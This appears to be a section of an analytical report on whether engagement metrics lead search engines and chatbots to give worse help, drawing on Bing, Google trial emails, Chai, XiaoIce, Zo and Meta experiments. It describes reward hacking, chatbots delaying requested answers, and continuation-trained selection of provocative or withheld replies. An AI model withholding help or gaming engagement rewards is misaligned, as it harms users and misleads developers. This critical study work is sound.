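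The experiment supports the assumption about timing in the worked example at the start, where withholding help lengthens the first session but leads to fewer later ones. It gives weaker evidence about how fast that loss grows, because people who had made more than two of the bad queries did not start significantly fewer sessions than people who had made one or two. Song and colleagues advise companies to keep such tests running and not to trust good figures from the first few days.

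Worse results don't always produce more queries. *Fading away dilution and user behaviour* (2013), a workshop paper, compared a commercial search system with a deliberately degraded version of it. Searchers avoided choosing the poor results as answers, but the rate at which they rephrased queries and the time they took were "remarkably unchanged". This may be compatible with the increase of 1% or 2% that Song and colleagues measured, because a change that small is easy to miss without a very large number of users. The increase of more than 10% at Bing suggests that the size of the effect depends on how bad the results are.

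### Leaving without a click

Someone who makes one query and leaves without clicking on anything may have found the answer on the results page. A person who searches for the weather in New York, for example, can read the forecast at the top of the page. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) pointed this out in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* and called it good abandonment. For years, researchers had generally interpreted such visits as failures of the search engine.

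Li, Huffman and Tokuda, who worked at Google, sampled queries from the United States, China and Japan after which users neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. They first judged from the wording of each query whether an ideal results page could have answered it. The resulting shares are upper limits because they include queries marked "maybe".

| Country | Abandoned queries a results page could answer, phones | Same share, PCs |
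|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

They then looked at the pages Google had returned. For these answerable queries, they judged that the page had clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of cases on phones and 56% on PCs. They could not ask the users, so these figures are based on the researchers' guesses about what the users wanted.

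A search company that counts only clicks will undervalue a weather forecast at the top of the results page, because users who read it don't need to click. Removing the forecast would raise the click count by sending users to a weather site, where they would take longer to get the same information. Measuring success without this bias has proved difficult. *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) still described good abandonment, where users leave without clicking because the results page answered their question, as hard to predict.

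A chatbot's provider faces the problem more often, because the answer is usually in the reply itself and the user has nothing to click.

### What Google discussed, tested and did

Google's executives argued about the same conflict in 2019, and some of their emails later became public through an antitrust case that the Justice Department and a group of states filed in 2020. In August 2024 a federal court held that Google unlawfully monopolizes the markets for general search and for the text ads that appear with search results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024). The monopoly depended on exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers.

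In February 2019 Google declared a "Code Yellow", an internal emergency, because it feared it would miss its target for search revenue. For seven weeks, engineers from the search and Chrome browser teams tried to find out why queries had slowed, according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023).

The trial exhibit Gomes (2023) contains an email thread from the same month about a proposed goal of increasing commercial queries by 2% that year. Shashi Thakur, who worked on search, objected that helping people finish their tasks faster could reduce queries at first, even if it brought more later. Thakur argued that the team could not fine-tune the number of queries without abandoning that work. Nick Fox, another executive, accepted that some improvements would reduce queries but saw no reason not to look for reasonable changes that would add them. Google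 removed the figure from its company-wide goals, though apparently because a colleague feared that a leak would raise investors' expectations. Ben Gomes, then head of search, thought aspiring to more queries was good but worried that his team was "getting too close to the money".

In March Gomes drafted a reply to Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, who had called for "drastic steps on the query side". Gomes wrote that Google could easily get more queries in the short term in ways that were bad for users. His examples, as The Star reported, were turning off spell correction, turning off ranking improvements, and putting suggested refinements all over the page. He testified that he had written the draft in annoyance, that he did not believe he had sent it, and that the examples were "things that we would never do" (*USA v Google*, 2023).

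According to the draft, queries would also "have a subtly bad effect as a launch metric", even if Google decided against changes that harmed users. A launch metric helps a company decide which changes to release. A team that would never turn off spell correction might still delay a feature that saves users a search, because the feature would lower the team's query count.

A few weeks later, Google faced a real case of this in Chrome. In emails from April and May 2019, executives discussed whether to undo changes to the browser's address bar that had been live for seven months (Dischler, 2023). The changes made Chrome easier to use but reduced the number of searches. When Google removed them for some users as a test, the number of queries rose by an amount that is redacted in the published exhibit, and some of those users complained on Reddit about what they took to be a bug.

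Anil Sabharwal, who led the Chrome team, wrote that everyone agreed undoing the changes would be worse for users, and he asked to hold off on doing so. His team had found other ways to raise queries, including better search suggestions, that he believed were also good for users. Jerry Dischler, from the advertising side, replied that Google was about to miss its revenue plan and asked whether it was worth reconsidering. The emails end without an answer. Sabharwal also wrote that if Google had known the effect on queries, it would probably have held back the original changes until it had others to balance them. Users would then have waited longer for a better address bar, the kind of subtle effect Gomes had predicted.

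Google did change its metric. Gomes testified that he and Raghavan eventually agreed to count "semantic user needs", which are groups of similar queries within one visit. Searching for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" counts as two queries but one need. Searching for a restaurant next would normally count as a second need. Making people rephrase a query therefore adds nothing to the count, and Gomes expected the number of needs to rise even if queries fell. A chatbot company could similarly count problems instead of messages, so four questions from a user about one spreadsheet formula would count once. But two searches for a costume also count as one need when the user gives up, so the metric still doesn't show whether the search succeeded.

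Responding to the trial evidence, Google spokesperson Peter Schottenfels said the company's ordinary search results are "not affected by our ads systems" or by the ads it shows. His statement addresses ranking, but the dispute over Chrome was about the browser. Gomes also testified that Google has no direct way to increase queries except by doing a better job with search. His own draft and the Bing bug both contradict this for the short term. Still, these documents do not show Google making its search results worse to get more queries. They show executives discussing the temptation, and Google testing a step back in Chrome that it knew would be worse for users.

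### From search results to chatbot replies

For people with a task to finish, search supports two of the argument's five premises: a good answer tends to end the session, and a product can lengthen sessions by answering badly. Search also shows that large companies will reward a measure like session length, as the first premise requires, although people at both Microsoft and Google saw the danger and pushed for a better measure. Chatbot developers can do the same, so whether they select for session length has to be checked company by company.

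The premise about training labels remains almost untested. A bug made Bing's results worse, and Song and colleagues chose a worse algorithm on purpose. Neither case involved a ranking system learning to withhold good results because users then searched again. As Li and colleagues point out, search engines have long learned their rankings from clicks, which reward a result for looking useful. A chatbot trained on continuation labels is rewarded directly when the user sends another message, so it could learn to withhold good answers without any engineer choosing a worse version.

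Lost users are more likely to outweigh the gain when people can easily notice bad service and leave. Bing's users could try Google, while Google's exclusive contracts probably made its own users less likely to go elsewhere. Searchers can also see at a glance that the first three results are wrong. A chatbot's partial answer may be correct and well written, and the user may not know that the chatbot could have supplied the rest. Searchers stayed away because they lost trust, but chatbot users might lose it later or not at all.

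## Chai: rewarding replies that keep the conversation going

In the search cases, a bug or an engineer's choice made the results worse, and users then ran extra queries. Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, trained a model to pick replies that keep users talking, and it published the results. Microsoft had made long conversations the goal of a chatbot several years earlier.

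### Turns per session at Microsoft

Microsoft released XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in 2014. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) measured its success by conversation-turns per session, the average number of turns between the chatbot and the user in a session. Shum, He and Li expected one turn from web search, one to three from a personal assistant, three to seven from a system for tasks such as customer service, and ten or more from a social chatbot. The high target makes sense for a companion because its users come for the conversation, but in a system meant to help with a task, a high count may only mean that the help was slow.

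XiaoIce also answered questions, and the target is harder to defend in that role. Shum and colleagues reproduce a chat in which a user asks what time it is. XiaoIce could give the time immediately, but it first says something related, to understand the user better and lead the chat somewhere more interesting. It gives the time at the end of the conversation, then asks whether the user is planning a trip. The early replies are partial answers because they withhold the time the user asked for. Shum and colleagues offer the chat as a good example of combining intelligence with social skill, but it doesn't show how often XiaoIce delayed answers this way.

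In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Microsoft researchers Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) note that a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can inflate the number of turns in a session, while a skill that completes a task for the user reduces it. They expected both effects to reverse in the long run, as users tired of the bland chatbot and came to trust the useful one. They therefore averaged turns per session over one to six months, and also counted active users.

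The long average gives less protection than it seems to, because users who leave stop contributing sessions. Suppose half of the users chat for 30 turns per session and half for 10, for an average of 20. If the second half leave, the average rises to 30. The loss would show up only in the count of active users.

XiaoIce's average rose from 5 turns in 2014 to 23 in 2016. It was still 23 in 2018, although the number of active users had grown from 150 million to 660 million since 2016. Zhou and colleagues say that better conversation kept the average up while new task skills pulled it down. The longest conversation they recorded lasted more than 29 hours. Although the team aimed for long sessions, it set a 30-minute timeout on each one to protect users' health.

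Extra questions do not reliably lengthen a conversation. *Alquist 2.0* (2020), about a chatbot in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition, describes an A/B test of two openings. One had three short exchanges, such as asking the user's name and hobbies. The other added five more, about family, holidays, work, pets and other chatbots. The developers expected the longer opening to produce longer conversations, but the results were nearly identical across about 900 conversations per version. The test included only conversations that users had rated, so it may have missed people who found the questions tiresome and left.

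### Turning a departure into a label

The chatbot in Chai's experiment was GPT-J, an openly available language model with 6 billion parameters. Irvine and colleagues fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland. Paid raters find engagement hard to judge, so the researchers used the continuation label to tell engaging replies from dull ones. Meta later used a similar signal for its chatbots.

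A reply counts as good if the user sends at least K more messages after it, so the last K replies in a session count as bad and all earlier ones count as good. With K = 1, only the final reply is bad. The table applies the rule to the spreadsheet question from the first section and to a dull chat.

| Session | Labels with K = 1 | Labels with K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One complete answer, then the user leaves | bad | bad |
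| One complete answer, the user says thanks, the chatbot says "You're welcome" | good, bad | bad, bad |
| The same answer in four pieces | good, good, good, bad | good, good, bad, bad |
| A dull chat that the user abandons after four replies | good, good, good, bad | good, good, bad, bad |

The last reply before the user leaves is always labeled bad, whether it bored the user or solved the problem. The label also can't distinguish the four-piece answer from the dull chat. With K = 1, a complete answer is labeled good if the user says thanks, and the "You're welcome" that follows is labeled bad if the user then leaves. With K = 2, the complete answer is labeled bad too. Irvine and colleagues found that K = 2 lengthened conversations more than K = 1, and that higher values brought no further gain.

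In a blog post about the method, Chai treats the end of a conversation as a sign of a bad response, along with users' requests for a new reply and their edits to the chatbot's text. That is a reasonable guess on an entertainment app, where people often leave because they have lost interest. Some leave for reasons unrelated to the wording of the reply, such as a bus arriving, but these cases mostly cancel out over millions of examples. Departures after a solved problem would not cancel out in the same way, because if complete answers regularly come just before the user leaves, a reward model can learn to score them lower.

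### Choosing the best of four replies

Irvine and colleagues drew their training data from 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. The reward model was a version of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. It read the recent conversation and a possible reply, and estimated the probability that the label would be good:

score of a reply = P(good label | the reply and the conversation so far)

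The app then used best-of-N selection with N = 4, choosing among four replies that GPT-J wrote to each user message.

Such a filter could sharply reduce how often users get complete answers, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a chatbot writes four candidate replies, each with an 80% chance of being complete, and the reward model always picks a partial one if there is one. The user gets a complete answer only when all four candidates are complete, which happens 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. With sixteen candidates, the figure falls to 3%. A real reward model would be less consistent, so these are worst cases. In Chai's tests, going from four candidates to sixteen lengthened conversations by a further 13.62%, but Irvine and colleagues kept to four because more candidates cost more and made users wait longer.

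Each tenfold increase in training data also added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and a reward model trained on 24 million examples lengthened conversations by about 50%. A tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added only 5 points. A company with many users therefore has an advantage in learning what keeps people talking, because every conversation supplies new labels at no cost.

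The researchers ran live A/B tests of the chatbot with and without each reward model, usually comparing conversation lengths over twelve hours. If a reward model lengthened conversations more than the previous best, they ran a second test that followed at least 10,000 new users per group for thirty days.

Irvine and colleagues calculated average conversation length using only conversations with at most 100 messages, because a few very long ones can swing the average. On one day in October 2022, half of the 531,044 conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500. With this cutoff, a change that stretched a conversation from 90 messages to 110 would remove it from the average and could make the chatbot look worse. The app also limited users who did not pay to 70 messages a day, which cut some conversations short even if the user was enjoying them.

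### The thirty-day comparison

The most informative test compared three reward models with the chatbot alone. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply rather than regenerate it, and the third whether both would happen. Each version had its own group of new users for thirty days.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Retention at day 30 |
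|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| User does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

All the figures are changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model. If 100 of every 1,000 users of that chatbot were still active on day thirty, the three versions would have kept about 112, 125 and 130.

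A developer who chose among the three versions by conversation length would have released the one that retained the fewest users. The version that predicted regeneration barely lengthened conversations, but its gain in retention was twice as large.

The gap between those two versions is 12.6 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the margin on that gap is about 6.3 points, so the difference is probably real. The third version's lead over the second is 5.6 points, which is within the margin. The test is good evidence that predicting continuation alone was the weakest choice for retention, but it does not show which of the other two was better.

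Irvine and colleagues write in their summary that the method increased conversation length by up to 70%, "which translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. Their own comparison does not support such a direct link. The version with the 30.3% gain in retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%, and the version with longer conversations retained fewer people than that one.

Their usual procedure could also have hidden this result. A reward model normally reached the thirty-day test only if it beat the previous best on length. After the continuation model's gain of 23.6%, a model with a gain of 3.6% would have failed in the first twelve hours, and nobody would have measured its retention. The gains in retention also built up slowly. They rose with the logarithm of the number of days, so they grew as much between days 6 and 30 as between days 1 and 5.

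Regeneration may be the better signal because it shows that a user disliked a particular reply. A label based only on whether the user sends more messages can miss this if the user asks for another reply and carries on chatting. Regenerations are also more common. Chai counted about 14 million a day, compared with 6 million ends of conversations. But the share of replies that users regenerated fell by almost the same amount in all three versions, so something else about the selected replies must explain the differences in retention.

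However, retention rose by 12.1% even in the version that rewarded only continuation. Compared with using no reward model, longer conversations went together with higher retention on this app. But conversation length was a poor guide when the developers had to choose between different ways of improving the chatbot, which is what they normally use a metric for.

### Evidence that length tracks quality

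Conversation length doesn't only measure how much help a chatbot withholds, because making the product worse can also shorten conversations. Irvine and colleagues found that adding one second of delay to each reply made conversations 3.01% shorter, and adding two seconds made them 6.10% shorter. Bing's users, by contrast, had searched more when their results got worse.

Slower replies could explain part of this drop by leaving time for fewer exchanges, without making anyone enjoy the conversation less. A user who has ten minutes to spare and spends half a minute on each exchange gets through 20 exchanges. If every reply takes a second longer, the user gets through 19.4, a fall of 3.2%. With two extra seconds, the fall is 6.3%. These figures are close to the ones Chai measured, although the half-minute is a guess.

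Star ratings are better evidence because they don't depend on how long users stay. The app asked users to rate about 5% of replies from one to four stars. Irvine and colleagues trained reward models to predict those ratings instead of the user's next message. Choosing replies likely to get at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and raising the threshold to three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Choosing replies likely to get four stars made no measurable difference. Users who got fewer bad replies stayed longer, so conversation length on an entertainment app reflects something people like. The same may be true of a homework helper whose pupils enjoy the subject, but someone trying to fix a broken formula should usually need fewer messages when the replies are better.

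### Long sessions and return visits on Zo

Microsoft ran a similar chatbot called Zo in North America from 2016 to 2019. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) examined the complete chat logs of 2,000 of Zo's roughly one million users. It counted exchanges per session and total sessions for each user, much as Bing's engineers separated queries per session from sessions per user. The 10% of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than average, while the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones.

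Brinkman and Grudin ask whether designers should encourage long conversations if people then come back less. They warn that they cannot answer this from their data, because they observed users without assigning anyone to a longer or shorter conversation. People who like one long chat may simply differ from people who drop in often. Zo's poor memory may also have mattered, since users who had confided in it found the next day that it had forgotten everything.

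The way the researchers measured sessions could produce the pattern on its own. A new session began after 30 minutes of silence, so 60 messages exchanged with Zo in one evening could count as one long session, while the same 60 spread over six separate breaks would count as six short ones. Averages also vary more among users with few sessions. A user with only one session can reach the top tenth if it is very long, but a user with twenty has to average that length across all of them.

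In the same data, some groups had both longer sessions and more of them. Brinkman and Grudin sorted users by their apparent motive for talking to Zo. People who treated it as a girlfriend averaged 40 exchanges per session and 10 sessions, and people looking for friendship averaged 23 exchanges and 12 sessions. Those who mainly wanted conversation averaged 18 exchanges and 4 sessions. Long sessions did not put everyone off, but Chai's random assignment is much better evidence about what happens when a developer selects for length.

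Users who came mostly for Zo's games and other built-in skills averaged only 7.5 exchanges per session and 3.3 sessions. Zhou and colleagues had predicted that useful skills would shorten XiaoIce's sessions but strengthen its bond with users. The Zo figures don't support the prediction of a stronger bond, though the games may have appealed more to people who were less attracted to the chatbot.

### What the Chai experiment can't show

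Chai provides strong evidence for two premises of the argument about session length. The company selected replies for their effect on conversation length, and using a label that credited individual replies made conversations longer. Another premise, that solving a user's problem ends the session, hardly applied because most people did not open the app with a problem to solve. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether problems were resolved, and their results do not show that any user went without help.

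The researchers also did not report how the replies their reward model preferred differed from the others. The preferred replies may have been funnier, more dramatic, more flattering or more likely to end with a question. Any of those traits could lengthen a conversation even if the reply left nothing out. The researchers released their models and data, so someone else could check, for example by giving the reward model pairs of complete and partial answers to the same practical question and seeing which it scores higher.

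GPT-J was small even by the standards of 2023, and a version fine-tuned on novels often could not have explained a spreadsheet error properly, so it had little opportunity to withhold a useful answer. A current assistant can usually write the complete answer, so training on the same label could more easily teach it to hold some of that answer back.

Most of the authors worked for Chai, which had a commercial interest in showing that its method kept users. The paper also reads like an unfinished draft, with "X%" in several places where a result should be, including the size of the gain from K = 2. The thirty-day comparison is complete, and Chai had no obvious reason to invent its least flattering result, the weak retention of the continuation model.

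### Chai's methods since 2023

Most of what is public about Chai's later methods comes from the company. A timeline on its website lists the release of best-of-four selection in March 2023. For May, it lists training to make sessions less likely to end, and for June, a reward model meant to produce fewer regenerated replies and longer sessions. The June model therefore kept the combination that had done best in the thirty-day comparison. Later entries describe goals in terms of screen time.

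The company's researchers also changed how they measured engagement. In the 2023 blog post, Chai called retention its "north star metric". *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), on combining several smaller chatbots, argues that retention may not match what developers really care about and adds a measure of time spent in the app. This measure is the share of the whole test group that is engaged at a given moment, counting users as engaged if they interact shortly before or after it. People who have left the app stay in the group, so the measure falls when users stop returning. It is harder than an average of messages per session to inflate by prolonging single sessions.

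Chai's *Applied Research* page, which describes its current work, still lists reward models and rejection sampling (another name for best-of-N selection). It also lists methods that train the chatbot directly on preferences and systems that route users to different models. Chai does not publish the labels these methods use.

Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, told Latent Space that waiting thirty days for a retention test was "insanely slow" and that the company had cut its feedback loop to about three hours. A three-hour test has to rely on an early signal that predicts retention. In Chai's own experiment, the most obvious early signal, conversation length, ranked three reward models in the wrong order, but Beauchamp's team may have found a better signal.

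VoiceRank, a site that summarizes podcasts, describes a 2025 episode in which Beauchamp and two of his engineers discussed chatbots that learn to end every message with a question when developers train them for engagement. This is a second-hand summary of an episode that Chai paid for, so it is only a lead. Counting the questions in the replies that Chai's published reward model scores highest would be an easy way to follow it up. In July 2026, Chai (2026) claimed annual recurring revenue of $100 million, while its app was going through Apple's review process.

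## Meta's chatbots: what predicting a reply selects for

Chai showed that a reward model trained to predict whether the user will write again can lengthen conversations, but it did not describe the replies this model preferred. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), at Meta and New York University, examined such replies in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using public logs from BlenderBot, a social chatbot Meta had put online. Meta later used a continuation signal in training the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

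### Six ways to score a BlenderBot reply

The logs contain 3.1 million messages each from BlenderBot and its users, sent between August 2022 and January 2023. Pang and colleagues tried six rules for labeling BlenderBot's messages as good or bad based on what the user did next. Under the "replied" rule, a continuation label with K = 1, a message is good if the user sent another one after it. Two other rules set a minimum length for the user's next message, one of 5 words and the other of 20. The remaining three required at least 5 words and a tone that was positive, joyful or not negative, respectively.

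For each rule, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate replies, and the researchers selected the one the classifier scored highest. This is best-of-N selection with N = 20; Chai had used N = 4. As a check, the researchers also selected the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability, a method that uses no information about users.

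| How the reply was chosen | Seeks information | Off-topic and seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly | Judges' net preference over ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot's ordinary reply | 32.5% | 3.0% | 17.0% | 9.0% | – |
| Most probable of 20 | 43.0% | 4.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% | +3.0 |
| User replies | 47.5% | 5.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1.0 |
| User writes 20 words or more | 46.0% | 4.5% | 17.0% | 12.5% | +12.0 |
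| User writes 5 words or more | 56.0% | 8.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% | +5.0 |
| 5 words or more, not negative | 60.0% | 8.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% | +8.5 |
| 5 words or more, positive | 41.0% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 6.0% | +6.5 |
| 5 words or more, joyful | 49.0% | 8.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% | +9.5 |

The last column gives the percentage of comparisons the new reply won minus the percentage it lost. Paid online workers judged the comparisons by choosing the more sensible, engaging and friendly of two replies to the same conversation. Replies chosen by the "replied" classifier won 32 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 35. This result shows no sign of a preference, but a real preference of ten points in either direction could easily go undetected in 100 comparisons. The researchers collected another 100 comparisons only for the signals that had done well in the first 100.

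Pang and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, to label the traits in the other columns, using 200 replies for each row. Its labels matched their own more than 90% of the time. Choosing the better of two replies was harder, and the model's choices matched theirs only 64.5% of the time, so they hired people for that task.

The samples are so small that the rise in unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5% is a change from 18 replies to 25, which chance could easily produce. Controversial replies rose from 34 to 49, or 7.5 percentage points. Chance could explain that too, since the margin of error is about 7.9 points if the two sets of replies are independent samples. The evidence for a difference between signals is much stronger. Selecting for a reply from the user gave nearly three times as many controversial messages as selecting for a joyful reply.

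Pang and colleagues suggest that the "replied" classifier picked controversial messages because they provoke the user into answering. This is a guess, and small quirks of the classifier may instead have decided which message won. The classifier gave BlenderBot's ordinary replies an average score of 0.957 out of 1, and the replies it picked averaged 0.999, so most candidates probably scored close to the maximum.

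The researchers also did not test the new versions with real users. They generated replies to existing conversations and had those replies judged, so nobody knows whether users would have answered the selected replies more often.

### Do continuation labels breed questions?

Picking the most probable candidate reply, without any data about users, raised the share of information-seeking replies from 32.5% to 43%. Rewarding continuation raised it to 47.5%, but the additional 4.5 points amount to nine replies out of 200, well within chance. The increase therefore doesn't show that rewarding continuation teaches a chatbot to ask questions. BlenderBot may have assigned high probability to such replies because a stock question such as "What do you do for fun?" fits almost any small talk.

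The largest increase, to 60%, came from the rule that required at least five words without a negative tone. Questions may be a good way to get a full sentence out of someone, which would explain the increase. A user can answer a statement with "lol", which satisfies the "replied" rule but is too short for the other five rules. The pattern isn't consistent, though, because the rule that required a positive tone produced fewer information-seeking replies than plain probability did.

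Off-topic questions would be more worrying, since a chatbot could use them to prolong a conversation that is otherwise finished. The "replied" classifier raised their share from 3% to 5%, or from six replies to ten. Three other classifiers reached 8%, or 16 replies. For two of those three, Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may ask slightly irrelevant questions to keep the user engaged, but they don't offer this explanation for "replied". The evidence is weak even for those two, because plain probability gave 4%, and comparing this many signals and traits is likely to produce a few large differences by chance.

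Most of these information-seeking replies were also not clarifying questions. BlenderBot's users came to chat, so a question about their hobbies seldom delayed an answer they were waiting for. Insincerity is the trait closest to withholding. One example the researchers gave GPT-3.5 was a speaker who asks what New York is, probably pretending not to know to keep the other person talking. Insincere replies made up 20% of the ordinary replies and 21% of those chosen by the "replied" classifier, so using the continuation label to select replies did not noticeably increase feigned ignorance.

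Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how much longer a conversation would last, which is closer to session length than whether the user replies once more. They labeled a chatbot message as good if the user sent at least 2, 3, 5 or 10 more messages. The best classifier was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the "replied" signal, and they dropped the conversation-length signal as too hard to predict. This fits the credit assignment problem, since one reply has little influence on what happens ten messages later.

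Yet Chai got longer conversations using the same kind of label with K = 2 than with K = 1. Chai could train on far more conversations, and it judged its reward models by live tests instead of accuracy. A signal too weak for a research team with 3.1 million messages may still be useful to a company with many times that number.

The user's next message is an unreliable guide for training general-purpose chatbots, too. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections of chats and asked whether it helps to train on the content of a user's feedback, such as a request for clarification, as well as on whether the feedback is positive or negative. Training on the content improved performance on a set of short questions written by people but not on a set of longer, more complex ones.

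### Hearts and goodbyes

A different experiment at Meta shows more clearly how a label can change the way a chatbot handles the end of a conversation, although it rewarded ending the conversation rather than continuing it. Users of the Meta AI assistant attach a heart to about one reply in a thousand, often to end a chat warmly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart.

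They then trained three versions of an assistant. They rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety, using reward models trained on expert annotators' choices. One version got no reward for predicted hearts. In the other two, predicted hearts had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. An A/B test with about a million prompts per version produced these results:

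| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question such as "How can I help you further?" about half as often as the version trained without hearts, although no one had asked for that change. In one example from Han and colleagues, a user greets the assistant, and it replies that it was nice to chat and wishes the user a wonderful day. With the higher weight, the assistant sometimes said goodbye in every message while the user was still typing.

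Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, or raising the score through a superficial feature of the replies instead of the quality the score is supposed to measure. They traced it to the labels, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received a heart, because people give hearts when they are leaving. Training on those labels led to nearly four times as many goodbyes.

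A continuation label should have the reverse effect, because it marks the last messages of a conversation as bad. Training on it should make goodbyes rarer and closing offers more common. Han and colleagues mention "whether a user continues the conversation" as a signal developers could use, but they did not test it. The BlenderBot figures are a reason for caution about this prediction, since choosing messages with the "replied" classifier produced hardly more questions than choosing them by plain probability.

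Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the heart model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of replies that received hearts, but none of those versions had been trained to increase that score. A signal can rank finished chatbots well and still cause bad behavior once a chatbot is trained to maximize it. Developers who find that session length and user satisfaction are correlated face the same risk if they train for longer sessions.

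Rewarding helpfulness in the same training run limited the damage but did not prevent it. At a weight of 0.1, Han and colleagues saw more goodbyes but none of the repetitive ones, and they considered this a reasonable compromise. The fifth premise of the argument requires that nothing else outweighs the gain from longer sessions, but in this experiment the outcome depended on the weight the developers chose.

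### Breadth and depth on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger

Meta uses a continuation signal in its social characters, a product with millions of users. People talk to the characters for entertainment, role-play or company, and users design some of them. In March 2026, Meta described its process for improving the characters, called CharacterFlywheel. Starting from its Llama 3.1, the company built 15 versions between March 2024 and March 2025. It launched the characters publicly in July 2024.

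Each new version went through an A/B test lasting seven days, and Meta reported two measures:

breadth = average, over all users in the group, of (days with any engagement ÷ days in the test)

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users who engaged at all

Total engagement can be, for instance, the number of messages sent. A user who chats on three days of the week scores 3/7 on breadth whether she sends one message a day or a hundred, but she contributes 3 messages to depth in the first case and 300 in the second. Breadth is therefore close to a short-term measure of retention. Depth counts as a session-length metric because it rises with the number of messages in a session, but it also rises when people start more sessions, so it combines two terms that Microsoft's search engineers had deliberately separated.

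The table shows how much each version released after the launch changed the two measures, relative to the version it was tested against. The last two columns give its win rate, which is how often Meta's reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old one's. Meta calculated this separately for conversations with ordinary users and those collected internally.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
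|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, from version 14, and 19.4% in depth, from version 13. Depth, like XiaoIce's average number of turns, can rise just because many light users leave. That is unlikely to explain the large gains here, since breadth, which counts everyone in the group, also rose.

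A version of Meta's characters that slowly wore out its users could still have passed a seven-day test. When Song and colleagues deliberately made search results worse, the loss of sessions took almost two weeks to show clearly. The overall rise in engagement with Meta's characters over the following months makes a large hidden loss less likely, but Meta notes that model updates were not the only cause.

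### Where p(continue) entered training

Meta trained a model to estimate p(continue), the probability that the user will write again within ten minutes. Someone who tries a suggestion and comes back after 15 minutes to report that it worked counts as having left.

Annotators compared the characters' replies, mostly on how engaging they were, and Meta trained reward models to predict their choices. The scores from these models were the characters' main reward, and Meta used them in two ways. In rejection sampling, Meta picked the most suitable of several models for each prompt, had it write multiple replies, and trained the next version to imitate the best one if it scored high enough. In reinforcement learning, the new version wrote its own replies and Meta adjusted it toward those that scored well. Meta used p(continue) only in rejection sampling, as an additional score for ranking the replies.

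Meta deliberately kept p(continue) out of reinforcement learning. In a small study, both p(continue) and a model that predicted thumbs-up ratings mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. But Meta found that models based on user signals had biases that a chatbot could exploit if it were trained directly on those models.

Two of these biases concern thumbs-up ratings. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to a concrete answer rather than to the early clarifying question that led to it, so the model learned to prefer long replies over clarifying questions. They also tend to give one at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or saying good night, much as Meta AI's users do with hearts. A continuation model should have the opposite biases. It should favor clarifying questions, even ones not worth asking, because answering them counts as continuing,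 and it should rate farewells low because the user is leaving. Meta does not report whether p(continue) showed these biases.

The other two could affect any user signal. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, may attract more positive labels than others, so a model can score well by recognizing the kind of conversation without evaluating the reply. The model's predictions may also depend on how satisfied the user was earlier in the conversation.

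*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* suggests what a model trained to predict continuation might learn from such conversations. Conversations tended to continue for longer after messages in which the chatbot attributed grand significance to something, as they did after romantic messages. The people in the study were unusually heavy users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. A model that predicts continuation will score such messages highly if the association is present, whether or not they cause the longer conversations.

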